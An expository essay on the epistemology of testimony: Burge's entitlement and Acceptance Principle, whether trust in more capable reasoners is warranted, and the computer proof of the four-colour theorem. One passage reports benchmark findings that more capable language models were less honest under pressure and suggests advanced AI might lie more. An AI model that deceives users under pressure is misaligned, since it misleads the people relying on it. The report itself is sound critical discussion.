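# Grounds for trusting a more capable reasoner beyond its track record

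## Three kinds of warrant for a mathematical belief

Suppose a friend tells you that 1,009 is prime, meaning that no whole number divides it except 1 and itself. You can do the divisions yourself, you can remember that she has been right about primes before and infer that she is right again, or you can just take her word. Philosophers use the word *warrant* for whatever makes the resulting belief proper from the standpoint of truth and knowledge. These routes differ in the warrant they give you, if they give you any.

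The choice of warrant hardly matters for 1,009, because you can do the arithmetic in a few minutes. It matters more when the claim comes from a reasoner, human or machine, whose work you could not check in a lifetime. A record of past successes may then help less than one would expect, which leaves taking the source's word. Philosophers disagree about whether anything warrants doing so before you have evidence that the source is reliable, and some have argued that reason alone can provide the warrant.

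### Dividing, counting and trusting

If 1,009 were the product of two smaller numbers, they could not both be above 31, because 32 × 32 is 1,024. One of them would be 31 or less, so some prime no greater than 31 would divide 1,009. The eleven primes in that range are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31. Each leaves a remainder (7 leaves 1, 19 leaves 2, 31 leaves 17), so 1,009 is prime. Working through this gives you a *first-person justification*, which is warrant from following the proof or calculation yourself.

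Suppose instead that you don't do the arithmetic. Over the years your friend has made forty claims about which numbers are prime, you looked each one up in a table, and she was right every time. If you infer from this that she is right about 1,009, you have an *inductive warrant*, one that rests on how often a source has been right before. Your evidence includes nothing about the number itself. If she had said 1,007 instead, the same forty successes would have supported her just as well, and you would have believed something false, since 1,007 is 19 × 53.

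Suppose, finally, that she has never said anything about primes before, and you believe her without considering whether she is reliable. If your belief is warranted, its warrant is an *entitlement*, which is a warrant to rely on a source or capacity without first having reasons to think it reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares this with the right to vote, which citizens have whether or not they know it. The comparison is limited because a legislature can give the vote to anyone it likes, while a right to believe must have some connection to getting things right.

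The American philosopher Tyler Burge worked out the account of entitlement that matters most here. In 1993 Burge split warrant into *justification*, which consists in reasons the believer has, and entitlement, which does not consist in reasons. By that test your divisions and your friend's forty successes both give you justifications, since the remainders are reasons and so is the record. Taking her word would give you an entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* lists the other things that Burge thinks people may rely on in this way: perception, memory, and deductive and inductive reasoning. This is less permissive than it sounds. As Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains, you do not need an argument that the capacity is reliable, but the capacity does need to be reliable, at least when it works normally in normal conditions. (Crispin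 Wright uses the same word for a right to take the presuppositions of an inquiry for granted, which is a different idea.)

One argument that a belief can be warranted without reasons is that a toddler who sees a red ball has a perfectly good belief that it is there, even though she could not argue that her eyes are reliable. Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, give this argument and another that they think settles the matter: reasons are propositions that can serve as premises, a visual experience is not a proposition, and so the warrant for believing one's eyes cannot consist in reasons. Many epistemologists disagree and count experiences as reasons.

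In mathematics, working something out is closer to trusting something than it first looks, because even your own division relies on entitlement. By the time you reach 31, you are trusting your memory that 7 left a remainder, and you would need memory to follow any argument that your memory is sound. Majors (2015), in *What Entitlement Is*, holds that on Burge's view you are also entitled to every belief you are justified in holding, because reasoning and understanding are capacities you rely on. Majors separates pure justifications from impure ones. Your justification is pure if you know why you may stop at 31, since every part of your warrant is then a reason. If you stop at the square root out of habit, without knowing why that works, it is impure, because your warrant is partly reason and partly a bare entitlement to that way of reasoning. Many people who can test a number for primality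 are in this position.

Burge later changed how he distinguished justification from entitlement. In 1993 he wrote that justifications "involve reasons that people have and have access to", and by access he meant only that the person could consciously think the reason. Around 2011, according to *What Is Epistemic Entitlement?* (2020), he began to require instead that the reason be operative, meaning that it helps support the belief. Graham and Pedersen attribute the change to the possibility of reasoning in parts of the mind that introspection cannot reach, such as those that work out the syntax of a sentence.

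Suppose it strikes you at a glance that 3 does not divide 1,009. An unconscious process has added the digits, got 10, and applied the rule that 3 divides a number exactly when it divides the sum of its digits. Under the 1993 wording you have an entitlement, because you could not call the reasons to mind, but under the later wording you have a justification, because reasons produced the belief. Either way, the reasons must operate in your own mind. A flawless proof in your friend's notebook gives you no justification of this kind until you follow it.

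### What makes a warrant a priori

An *a priori warrant* gets its force from reason or understanding, or from a capacity that contributes to them, and gets none from sense experience. These are the traditional positive and negative marks of the a priori, and Graham finds both in Burge.

It is not enough to define a priori justification as justification independent of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* points out that if "experience" means only the use of the five senses, then introspection, memory and testimony all count as a priori. A belief based on a friend's word would then qualify, even though the definition doesn't specify what reason contributes.

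Your eleven divisions have both marks, even though you learned numerals at school and used your eyes to read what you had written. The ink on the paper is not evidence that 1,009 is prime. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori* credits Kant with the point that the source of its justification makes knowledge a priori, wherever the belief itself came from. Burge's version, according to Begby's review of his *Cognition through Understanding*, is that experience may be causally necessary for acquiring an understanding of numbers without adding to the warrant that understanding provides.

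The premises of the inference from your friend's record are things you heard her say and things you saw in a table, so the inference lacks the negative mark and its warrant is empirical. One proposition can have both sorts of warrant, and *Knowledge, A Priori* lists several sources that philosophers have taken to justify mathematical beliefs empirically, including textbooks, mathematicians and computer results.

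Both justifications and entitlements can be either a priori or empirical. For example, your reliance on your eyesight is an empirical entitlement, and your reliance on your own power of deduction is an a priori one. Taking someone's word is much harder to classify. You have to hear your friend speak, and the dispute is over whether the hearing supports your belief or only delivers the claim to you, as your eyes deliver the digits. Burge once argued that such a warrant could be a priori, but later gave the argument up. On his account, a single empirical contribution makes the overall warrant empirical. Begby thinks that where reason and the senses both contribute, it is futile to insist on labelling the belief one or the other. Even if so, one can still ask how much of the support comes from each, and the answer affects how far the trust can extend.

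None of this makes a priori warrant infallible. Take 1,007 and try the seven primes up to 17. None of them divides it. Of the 22 numbers between 900 and 1,023 that pass those seven tests, 18 are prime, so you now have a decent reason to think that 1,007 is prime, and the whole of it comes from arithmetic. Then you try 19. (This is inductive reasoning inside mathematics, which Burge counts as a priori when its premises are. An inductive warrant drawn from a person's record is another thing.)

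Experience can also take away an a priori warrant. A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens a warrant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways this can happen. A defeater may override the warrant by counting against the belief, as when you find that a respected table of primes leaves out 1,009. Or it may undercut the warrant without counting against the belief. If you learn that the coffee you drank before dividing contained a drug that impairs arithmetic, you can no longer rely on your remainders, though you have learned nothing about 1,009. John Hawthorne, whom the encyclopedia cites, gives cases in which someone works carefully through a proof and then gets evidence that he is mad, or hears from an expert that the proof is probably mistaken.

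Some writers call a fact a "defeater" even if nobody knows it. In that sense, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains, the drug in your coffee could stop you from knowing that 1,009 is prime while leaving your belief justified. For questions about whom to trust, it is more useful to count only information the believer has.

Philip Kitcher resisted the idea that experience could defeat an a priori warrant. He thought that anyone who had a priori justification, if there were such a thing, could ignore empirical information about the world. Hilary Putnam went further and tied the a priori to truths that it is always rational to believe. On either view, the coffee case would show that your division never gave you an a priori warrant. Burge answers by distinguishing the source of a warrant's support from the sources of its possible defeat.

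The main question is whether that separation holds. One objection is that if news of the drug would destroy your warrant, the warrant must have depended all along on evidence that you were sober. Begby reports Burge's reply that your faculties must in fact be working properly, but you don't argue from the premise that they are. This seems right for calculation. People don't check that they are sober before doing long division, and it would be strange to say that their sums therefore lack warrant. If the same holds for testimony, then learning that your friend was drunk would defeat your trust in her, although you never needed proof that she was sober.

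Michael Williams raised a more serious objection to Fred Dretske, who defends a related notion of entitlement as a right without duties. Williams argued that if a challenge can cancel the right, then the right carries a duty to answer the challenge. So if someone asks in earnest why you believe your friend about primes, "she told me" may no longer be enough. Entitlement seems better at explaining why you may start out trusting someone than how that trust survives a serious question.

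### When the source is more capable

Your friend may be no better at arithmetic than you are, whereas a *more capable* reasoner solves problems that you cannot solve, and perhaps gives answers that you cannot check. Solving and checking are separate abilities. Finding out by trial that 1,007 is composite takes eight divisions, but confirming it takes one multiplication if somebody gives you the factors 19 and 53. If your friend gives you two factors of a 300-digit number, you can multiply them by hand in a weekend. If she says only that a 300-digit number is prime, checking her claim by trial division would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer can check it quickly with a better method, but then you are trusting the computer and whoever wrote the program.

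You need to rely on a speaker only when you cannot check her claim yourself. She must then have *competence*, meaning that what she believes is right, and *sincerity*, meaning that she says what she believes. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) describes an old dispute about what the hearer needs before believing her. Followers of David Hume want grounds for thinking a speaker competent and sincere, while followers of Thomas Reid believe her unless they have grounds for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* adds that she may also express herself badly.

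Greater competence does not make a reasoner more sincere, and a brilliant mathematician is better placed than a poor one to pass off a false proof. Researchers have tried to measure honesty and accuracy separately in language models. In these tests, a model is *honest* if what it says under pressure matches the belief that the testers elicited from it beforehand, and *accurate* if that belief is correct. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared 27 models and found that models trained with more compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86 per cent for accuracy and 69 per cent for honesty. Its honesty score was higher, at 74 per cent, with extended reasoning switched off.

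These models are old, the tests were designed to provoke falsehoods, and a correlation across 27 models from five families may reflect their makers' training choices as much as their size. A model may also not believe the answers it gives when nobody is pressuring it. Still, the figures give some reason to doubt that a source will become more truthful simply by becoming more able.

On Burge's view, as Graham presents it, an entitlement to believe a source largely survives the source's insincerity. If your friend lies to you once, your belief is false but still has its warrant, as a belief based on a visual illusion may. If she lies habitually, you have left normal conditions, perhaps without noticing, but the warrant persists as long as you have no reason to suspect the change. Some philosophers would say that you are then only blameless, which falls short of having a warrant. Either way,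 a warrant that persists among habitual liars is little help to someone deciding how much to rely on a source. For understanding speech, Graham takes "normal conditions" to mean those in which the human language faculty evolved and in which each of us learned to talk. The speakers in those conditions were other people, so if a right to believe speakers rests on such conditions, it is also not obvious that it extends to a source that is nothing like a person.

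Falling back on the track record may not help where you most need it, because the record contains only claims that somebody has checked, and these tend to be the easier ones. Suppose your friend has secretly memorised the 1,229 primes below 10,000. You test her forty times on numbers in your table, which also stops at 10,000, and she is right every time. Then she tells you that some twelve-digit number is prime, but she is guessing. Even four thousand successes would not have revealed this, because every test fell in the range where her method worked. Past successes support trust in a new case only if it resembles the old ones in the respects that affect success, including difficulty. Similarly, forty honest answers to questions in which she had no stake are weak evidence that she will be honest about one in which she has a large stake. People sometimes check a hard claim years later, and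 a record that includes such claims, sorted by difficulty, is better evidence. But the claims for which people would most want a superior reasoner are harder than any that have been checked so far.

If your friend turned overnight into something far cleverer and far less like a person, your eleven divisions would give you as much warrant as before, but her forty successes would give you less. Whether an entitlement to take her word would survive depends on what it rested on to begin with. So whenever someone relies on a better reasoner, we should ask what carries the warrant and whether it would survive if the reasoner were more capable and stranger.

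## Taking a mathematician's word for a theorem

Suppose a stranger on a train tells you that she is a mathematician and that every whole number is the sum of four squares. Are you justified in believing her? You can check a few numbers, such as 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 and, if 0 counts as a square, 6 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 0, but you can't check them all. Lagrange proved the theorem in 1770, but you have no idea how a proof would go. You also know nothing of her track record, and you have only her word that she is a mathematician.

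### The demand for evidence

Followers of David Hume say that you may not take a mathematician's word for a theorem until your own observations and inferences give you grounds for thinking her sincere and competent. Philosophers call this view *reductionism* because it reduces the warrant for believing what people say to the warrants that perception, memory and inference supply.

Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* (2006) sketches a modern version, drawn from Elizabeth Fricker, Peter Lipton and Stephen Schiffer. You infer that the speaker said it partly because she believes it, and believes it partly because it is true. You rely, not necessarily consciously, on what you know about why people say and believe things. The inference is easy when somebody tells you that it is raining, since you know how people find that out, but harder with a theorem, because you may have no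 idea how often people who think they have a proof are mistaken. Malmgren thinks it plausible that the hearer needs more evidence as the subject becomes more complex.

Thomas Reid's main argument against requiring evidence before trust was that children could never learn anything from adults if they waited for evidence that adults were truthful. Tony Coady turned this into an objection to inferential accounts in general. He argued that much of what you know about why people say things is something people told you, so it cannot be what first entitled you to believe them. Malmgren replies that small children have a default right to believe what they hear, but that they lose it, or at least can no longer gain knowledge by it alone, once they understand how people lie and make mistakes. This reply is sensible, but it concedes that trust can come before evidence. The remaining disagreement is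 about what happens to that right when the child grows up.

### Burge's argument for trusting by default

Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, took Reid's side for adults too. According to his *Acceptance Principle*, you are entitled to accept a proposition that someone presents as true, provided you understand it, "unless there are stronger reasons not to". Presenting as true includes asserting, reporting and telling, but not guessing or suggesting. Burge conceded that adults often move well beyond this default when they decide whom to rely on. He even wondered, admitting that he was exaggerating, whether the default alone could ever settle whom to trust for anyone over eleven. But he claimed that reasoning about a speaker starts from it.

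The argument for the Principle, which Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs in detail, has four steps.

1. An intelligible message that presents something as true is a sign of a rational source. Only a being with beliefs and intentions can express a proposition, and a being has beliefs and intentions only if its thinking broadly answers to reasons.
2. A rational source is, other things equal, a source of truth. Nothing would count as a reason for a belief unless it gave some support to the belief's being true, and a rational person does not make assertions about matters on which she is incompetent.
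3. So an intelligible message presented as true is a sign, though a fallible one, that the thing is true.
4. So a hearer is entitled to accept the message unless there are stronger reasons not to.

On the train, you only need to understand the woman and have no reason to doubt her. The steps are a philosopher's explanation of why your trust is proper, and you don't have to go through them yourself. Burge regards the explanation as a priori because it doesn't appeal to observations of how often people tell the truth. It also doesn't appeal to anything peculiar to people. Graham writes that the source could be "a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob", and Burge discussed computer proofs in 1998.

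The obvious objection is that lying can be rational. If the woman wants to impress you, or has bet her neighbour that strangers will believe anything, she may have good reason to say something false. Burge answers that reason serves a person's interests but also has what he calls a *transpersonal* function, which is to present the truth whatever those interests are. Lying puts these functions in conflict, so even a prudent liar is less than fully rational. You may presume that no special interests are influencing a speaker unless you have some sign that they are.

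Burge gives three considerations in favour of this function. The evidence for a proposition does not vary with who is considering it or what they want. People who deceive themselves are irrational even if the deception makes them happier. And you may rely on your memory even when what you remember is inconvenient, such as that you owe somebody money.

A less obvious difficulty is Fricker's objection, noted in *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (Malmgren, 2013), that Burge uses "rational" in more than one sense. Someone who explains in flawless English that she has squared the circle is rational compared with a parrot, since she has beliefs and reasons for them. But to be a source of truth about circles, she would have to reason well about circles. Burge can partly answer this objection, since he thinks that a rational being's capacities for forming beliefs work reliably in normal conditions.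 That makes the circle-squarer unlikely to be wrong about most things, but it doesn't make her reliable about geometry. So Burge's argument seems stronger for the way to the station than for theorems, where a person of generally sound mind can easily be wrong.

### Memory in a long proof

The Principle could be true for a priori reasons without giving you an a priori warrant for the four-square theorem, because you had to hear the woman speak. Burge argued in 1993 that this need not matter. He began with Descartes's remark that by the end of a long deduction, you no longer have the middle steps in view and only remember having gone through them. Burge thinks that what you know at the end is still a priori.

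Suppose line 40 of a proof uses a lemma from line 3. The proof is ruined if you misremember the lemma, but "I remember proving the lemma" is not one of its premises and doesn't support its conclusion. Memory keeps the lemma available with whatever support it already had, and adds none. Burge calls such a process *purely preservative*, and he thought that hearing could work similarly. The sound of the woman's voice would enable your belief by getting the proposition to you, without supplying any of the belief's warrant. Your warrant for taking someone to have asserted the proposition would come from your understanding of "whole number", "sum" and "square".

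Burge restricted the claim to messages you can understand without looking around. If a mathematician points at a blackboard and says "that one is prime", you have to see which number she means, and Burge always counted your warrant in such cases as empirical.

Burge offered two other comparisons. A student may need to see a proof on a blackboard to understand it, but the chalk marks are not part of the evidence for the theorem. We can also imagine beings who put assertions directly into each other's minds, without using the senses. Burge thought they could learn from each other perfectly well, which suggested to him that our own warrant does not come from the senses.

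If all this is right, the woman can pass on knowledge as well as belief. Graham distinguishes your own warrant from the warrant that lies behind you. Your own warrant is the default entitlement, which you have even if she is guessing. The warrant behind you is her proof, if she isn't guessing. You don't acquire the proof by believing her, but it helps to make your belief knowledge. Burge held that this knowledge is a priori when both warrants are, and he thought that most of us once knew Pythagoras's theorem in this way. If she was only guessing, your belief is warranted but isn't knowledge, even if she guessed right.

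### Whether hearing adds warrant

The account has odd consequences outside mathematics. If the woman also tells you that housecats are smaller than koalas, your knowledge is empirical because hers is, but your own part of the warrant would still be a priori. The same would be true if she told you that many children have imaginary friends, which is Malmgren's example. Malmgren first found this result absurd, but later allowed that a defender of Burge could accept it, and rested her case on other objections.

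David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith gave the example of a clock in 1997. When you look at a clock, you see the position of two hands and come to believe that it is ten past four, yet your warrant for that belief depends on what you saw. So Burge can't show that your warrant for believing a theorem is independent of what you heard just by pointing out that you heard sounds and came to believe something about numbers. Believing the mathematician at once, without consciously inferring anything from her words, doesn't show this either, since an immediate belief can still have an empirical warrant. Malmgren credits them with the clock example and adds the case of someone who sees a light on in a professor's office and concludes that he is in.

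Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, perception, and memory*, replied that a mind connects words to their subject matter. An assertion that you seem to understand is a sign that somebody has reasons for it and is committed to its truth. He took this connection to be conceptual, unlike the connection between a clock's hands and the time. The difference is real, but it concerns how the woman's words are connected to the theorem, and you still rely on your hearing to know what she said.

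Graham thinks Malmgren oversimplifies Burge's argument. She reads Burge as assuming that a perception can support a belief only if the two are about the same things or a chain of conscious reasoning joins them, an assumption that the lit office example refutes. Graham replies that Burge never said the two must be about the same things, and that he would not have needed his analogies if he had relied on that requirement. Graham's reply clears Burge of a bad argument but leaves him with only suggestive comparisons.

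Anne Bezuidenhout objected in 1998 that the conventional meaning of a sentence often falls well short of what the speaker means by it, and the hearer fills in the rest from context. This happens even in mathematics. Suppose the woman had said "every number is the sum of four squares". She would be wrong if "number" included −1, and wrong about 6 if 0 did not count as a square, but you fill in what she means without noticing. Context can also settle whether she is asserting anything. A mathematician who says "there are only finitely many primes" may be starting a proof by contradiction that there are infinitely many. Purely conceptual understanding is therefore probably rarer than Burge supposed. This doesn't refute him, since he needed only some such cases, and a patient mathematician can spell out what she means.

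Malmgren's most persuasive objection starts from what people say when asked why they believe something. You would answer that a mathematician told you, and you would seem to be giving your reason. People who had followed the proof might also mention the mathematician, but if pressed for their justification they would start going through the proof, while you could only cite the mathematician again. And if her statement is among your reasons, your warrant is empirical, because you know of the statement only from hearing her make it.

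To avoid this, Burge would have to say that your belief about what she said causes your belief in the theorem without being a reason for it. That can happen. Suppose you know that there are seven boys in a room, and a hypnotist has arranged that your next belief, whatever it is, will make you believe that the room holds twelve children. You then come to believe that there are five girls in it. That belief causes your belief about the twelve children, and would have been an excellent reason for it, but it isn't your reason. Malmgren finds it very odd to suppose that people ordinarily learn from each other in this way, and she seems right.

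In 2013 Malmgren considered a compromise on Burge's behalf, that you might have an ordinary empirical warrant and also receive the mathematician's own a priori warrant by a separate route. She tests this by asking what would defeat the warrant you receive. Suppose you heard the theorem from the woman on the train, who relies on Lagrange's proof, while your brother heard it from a man who relies on Jacobi's proof of 1834. Neither of you knows anything about the proofs, and you both then hear that Jacobi's has a hole in it. If each informant's warrant had been passed on intact, your brother's would now be damaged and yours would not, which seems wrong when you are both in the same position. People who believe a theorem because they followed a proof have reason to doubt it if that proof is flawed, whereas people who accept it on someone's word have reason to doubt it if the speaker is incompetent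 or insincere, or if they misunderstood her.

### What Burge gave up and what he kept

By 2011 Burge had changed his mind. He now holds that human beings never have a purely a priori warrant for believing what others tell them, even when the message is a theorem. Graham traces the change to Burge's later work on perception. On Burge's view, a warrant comes from using a capacity that reliably leads to truth, and the warrant is empirical if the senses are a working part of that capacity. Understanding speech depends on the senses in this way, because you can't reliably understand people unless you are good at telling sounds apart and matching them to meanings.

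The comparison with diagrams fails for the same reason. A diagram that is badly drawn, or that you misread, can still prompt you to see why a theorem is true, and your warrant is then as good as anyone's. But if the noise of the train makes you hear "three squares" for "four squares", you will believe something false, since 7 is not the sum of three squares. To learn from the woman, you must get what she said right. Memory also differs from hearing in that it preserves a lemma you already had, whereas a conversation gives you something new to get right, namely that somebody has made an assertion. Burge still thinks that the beings who communicate without senses could have an a priori warrant, but ours depends on the capacities we have.

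Burge describes the empirical contribution as small, and the warrant as "barely empirical". Graham reports that some philosophers who heard him present the matter thought Burge should not have retracted anything. The argument from mishearing seems decisive, but Burge gave up only the claim that a particular belief you form by accepting someone's word can have a wholly a priori warrant. He kept the Acceptance Principle and the claim that it has an a priori basis in the nature of reason, which makes testimony reliable in normal conditions.

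### Whether reason makes speakers truthful

The claim about the nature of reason matters most for trusting unfamiliar sources, since it would apply to any rational being. Graham accepts the Principle but doubts this basis for it, partly because Burge infers that reason reliably presents truth from the fact that this is its function. Many things seldom fulfil their functions. Rabbits have a mechanism for detecting danger, and it may well go off more often when there is no danger than when there is. Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg. A capacity can have a function because it succeeds often enough to be worth having, which may be much less than half the time.

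Graham's next doubt is about perception. Much of what people tell us is something they saw or heard, so their word is no more reliable than their senses. Burge himself has held since 2003 that perception is not necessarily reliable, even in normal conditions. If so, it is hard to see how the reliability of testimony could follow from the nature of reason alone. This matters least in mathematics, because Burge still thinks that reasoning itself is necessarily reliable, and a mathematician who proves a theorem unaided relies on little else. But few mathematicians work unaided. If the woman on the train read Lagrange's proof in a textbook and took a lemma on trust, her belief in the theorem also depends on her eyesight and other people's word.

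The most serious doubt here is about sincerity. Graham agrees that reason has the function of giving a person true beliefs whatever her interests, but it does not follow that reason has the function of giving other people true beliefs. Suppose the result of an experiment will decide which of two scientists wins a prize. The evidence gives both of them the same reason to believe the result, and the loser would be irrational to believe otherwise. But announcing the result is an action, and people properly choose their actions in light of what they want. A scientist can therefore lie about the result without having reasoned badly, though she may be behaving badly.

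Burge's three considerations all concern what a person should believe, so they do not answer this. Graham does not conclude that you should distrust the woman, because he thinks speakers are reliably sincere in normal conditions. But he thinks the explanation may lie in contingent facts about human social life. If so, you may believe her, but the argument gives you no reason to extend the same trust to the Martian or the blob.

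### Whether a better mathematician deserves more trust

Even if Burge is right about reason, his argument gives no extra weight to a superior speaker. It requires only that she be rational, and a first-year student is rational too. The Principle applies to any speaker, even a stranger. Suppose a man across the aisle interrupts to say that some whole numbers need five squares. You have the same default entitlement to believe him, and the two entitlements cancel out. If she is a professor and he is a student, you have good reason to side with her, but you must first find out which is which. Your justification then comes from evidence about the speakers.

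A better mathematician is more likely to have a real proof of what she claims, so people who believe her will more often end up with knowledge. That is good luck for them, but it does not help anyone decide whom to believe.

Evidence of ability becomes important when a claim is surprising. If the woman says that last week she settled a problem that had been open for a century, you have strong reason to doubt her, because most people who say such things are wrong. Learning that she is brilliant might remove the doubt. Malmgren describes a similar case, in which one professor tells you a theorem, a second warns you that the first is unreliable, and you then catch the second spreading lies about the first. You may believe the theorem again, but your knowledge now depends on what you found out about the second professor, so it is empirical even by Burge's 1993 standards. The default entitlement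 works best for claims modest enough to raise no question, and the claims for which you would want a superior mathematician are rarely that modest.

Greater ability also doesn't make a speaker more honest. Suppose a speaker says what she believes nine times in ten, and her beliefs about theorems are right eight times in ten. Ignoring lies that happen to be true, 72 per cent of her statements are correct. If her beliefs were always right, the figure would rise only to 90 per cent. It might rise less, because a more capable speaker may notice more occasions when lying would benefit her, and the same worry applies to advanced AI. Burge lets you presume sincerity only while you have no reason to suspect a special interest. The woman on the train has no obvious stake in sums of squares, which does more to make her believable than any amount of ability would.

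## Relying on the computer proof of the four-colour theorem

A computer that works through a fixed list of cases has no motive to deceive you, but its answer may still be wrong. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer calculation that no human could read through. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of warrant they had for believing the result.

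### What the computer checked

The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that no two neighbouring countries match. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours. Three colours are sometimes too few, because Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany all border one another. Francis Guthrie conjectured the theorem in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in it eleven years later.

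Appel and Haken kept Kempe's strategy, which starts by assuming that some map needs five colours. Among such maps, consider one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. This map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for it, so the map wouldn't need five. Mathematicians call a piece of a map *reducible* if, like a country with three neighbours, it can't occur in a smallest counterexample.

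Kempe also dealt with a country that has four neighbours. Suppose that, going round it, they are red, green, blue and yellow. If you can't get from the red neighbour to the blue one by stepping only on red and blue countries, you can swap red and blue in all the countries you can reach. The red neighbour turns blue, and you can paint the middle country red. If you can reach the blue neighbour, your path and the middle country form a loop that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so the same kind of swap works with green and yellow. Euler's formula implies that every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so only the case of five was left. Kempe tried to make two swaps at once there, but Heawood showed that one can spoil the other.

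Appel and Haken got round this by using a long list of larger clusters, called *configurations*, in place of the single country with five neighbours. They had to show that every smallest counterexample would contain at least one configuration on the list, and that each configuration was reducible. John D. Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) gives the length of the list as 1,834. Other counts, such as 1,482, also appear because Appel and Haken later found that they could drop some configurations.

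Appel and Haken did the first part largely by hand. They gave each country a score of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner of the map, the scores add up to 12, however large the map is. They then devised several hundred rules for moving score from one country to another. Moving score doesn't change the total, so some country must end up with a positive score, and they showed that this can happen only if the map contains one of the configurations.

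The computer did the second part. Each configuration sits inside a ring of countries. For every way of colouring the ring with four colours, the program tries to extend the colouring inwards. Where this fails, it looks for Kempe swaps that will turn the ring's colouring into one that does extend, however the red-and-blue or green-and-yellow paths run through the rest of the map. For some configurations, the program first replaces the configuration with a smaller piece, which reduces the number of ring colourings it has to deal with. In 1913, George Birkhoff checked four countries inside a ring of six this way by hand. Such a ring has 31 essentially different colourings. The largest rings on Appel and Haken's list have fourteen countries and 199,291 colourings each.

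Philosophers tend to describe the calculation more simply. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, write that the computer verified that each of 1,834 graphs was four-colourable. But you could colour one of these configurations by hand in a few minutes, and that wouldn't show that the maps containing it can be four-coloured. The hard part was to show that the surrounding map can always be coloured in a way that extends to the configuration. The slip doesn't damage their argument, and they are careful to say that the computer's output concerns only the listed graphs. Proving the theorem also requires Appel and Haken's own mathematics.

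### Why no one has surveyed it

At a minute per colouring, a person would need 415 eight-hour days to check a single configuration with a ring of fourteen. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, who heard Haken lecture in the 1970s, recalls in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that the whole calculation took over 1,200 hours on what was then a supercomputer. A laptop could now do it easily, but the calculation is still just as hard for a person to read.

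The part Appel and Haken did by hand was hardly better. Ulrich Schmidt, a German student, checked about 40 per cent of it for a thesis in 1981 and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof, gave up, and wrote their own on the same plan. It has 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving score, and they used a computer for both parts. This simplified proof leaves less for people to do, which probably makes it more reliable.

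The computer scientist John McCarthy had already written, in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), that a more convincing proof would need "more use of the computer". He proposed running a program once and proving that the theorem is true if the program answers yes. A proof checker could then test that proof. Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, achieved something close to this in 2005 with Coq, a system for writing formal proofs and checking every step against the rules of logic.

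Before 2005, anyone who accepted the four-colour theorem had to trust programs written for the purpose and pages of human argument connecting their output to the theorem. Now they can instead trust Coq's kernel and the machine that runs it, and check for themselves that the formal statement means what it should. Gonthier's work didn't make the proof easier to understand. As Cook observes, everyone is satisfied that the theorem is true, but there is still no proof that a person could read and see why.

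### Tymoczko's premise about computers

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were changing the concept of proof. He agreed that people knew the theorem was true, but held that their knowledge was empirical. In a passage that Jeff Buechner quotes in his slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, Tymoczko wrote that this knowledge must be "qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program".

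A mathematician asked in 1977 how he knew that a certain configuration with a ring of fourteen was reducible could only say that the program had reported it. According to Tymoczko, to infer the mathematical fact from this report he needs a further premise, which Duede and Davey word as "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims." Nobody can establish this premise by reflecting on maps. People learn it from experience with computers, as they learn that a make of thermometer is reliable, and a conclusion that depends on an empirical premise is itself empirical.

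An exchange that Lipton remembers from the lecture makes the premise look rather demanding. Someone asked what type of computer Haken had used, and he answered that he didn't know, but it was blue, which in those days meant an IBM. The answer was a joke, and Haken could in any case rely on his colleagues to know about the machine. Still, if Tymoczko is right, Haken's knowledge of the theorem depended on the reliability of a computer he could identify only by its colour.

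Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that Tymoczko was right about the premise but wrong to think that computers had introduced it. Anyone who relies on a calculation assumes that the method is sound, that the instructions carry it out, that the person or machine calculating follows them, and that the reported result is the one that came out. You relied on the same assumptions when you divided 1,009 by the eleven primes up to 31, and you are more likely to make a slip than a good processor is. So if the theorem is empirical because of the reliability premise, the fact that 1,009 is prime seems to be empirical too. Duede and Davey report that Detlefsen and Luker concluded that mathematics had in some sense always been an empirical discipline.

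That conclusion is hard to accept if you think ordinary arithmetic is a model of a priori knowledge. You can avoid it by finding a relevant difference between a person and a machine, or by denying that either calculation needs the premise.

### Burge's reply

In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Burge denied that the premise was needed. In Duede and Davey's account, he started again from the use of memory in a long proof, and drew from it the general principle that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed". Memory is one such resource, and so is eyesight when you use it to read a proof. A thermometer isn't, because consulting it goes beyond reasoning. Burge counted the computer running Appel and Haken's program as a resource for reason, and concluded that we have "apriori prima facie entitlement to accept" what its printouts intelligibly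 present as true. On this view, Appel and Haken didn't first need evidence that the machine was sound, just as you don't need evidence that you are sober before you divide. But the entitlement is defeasible, so they would have lost it if they had learned that the machine was faulty.

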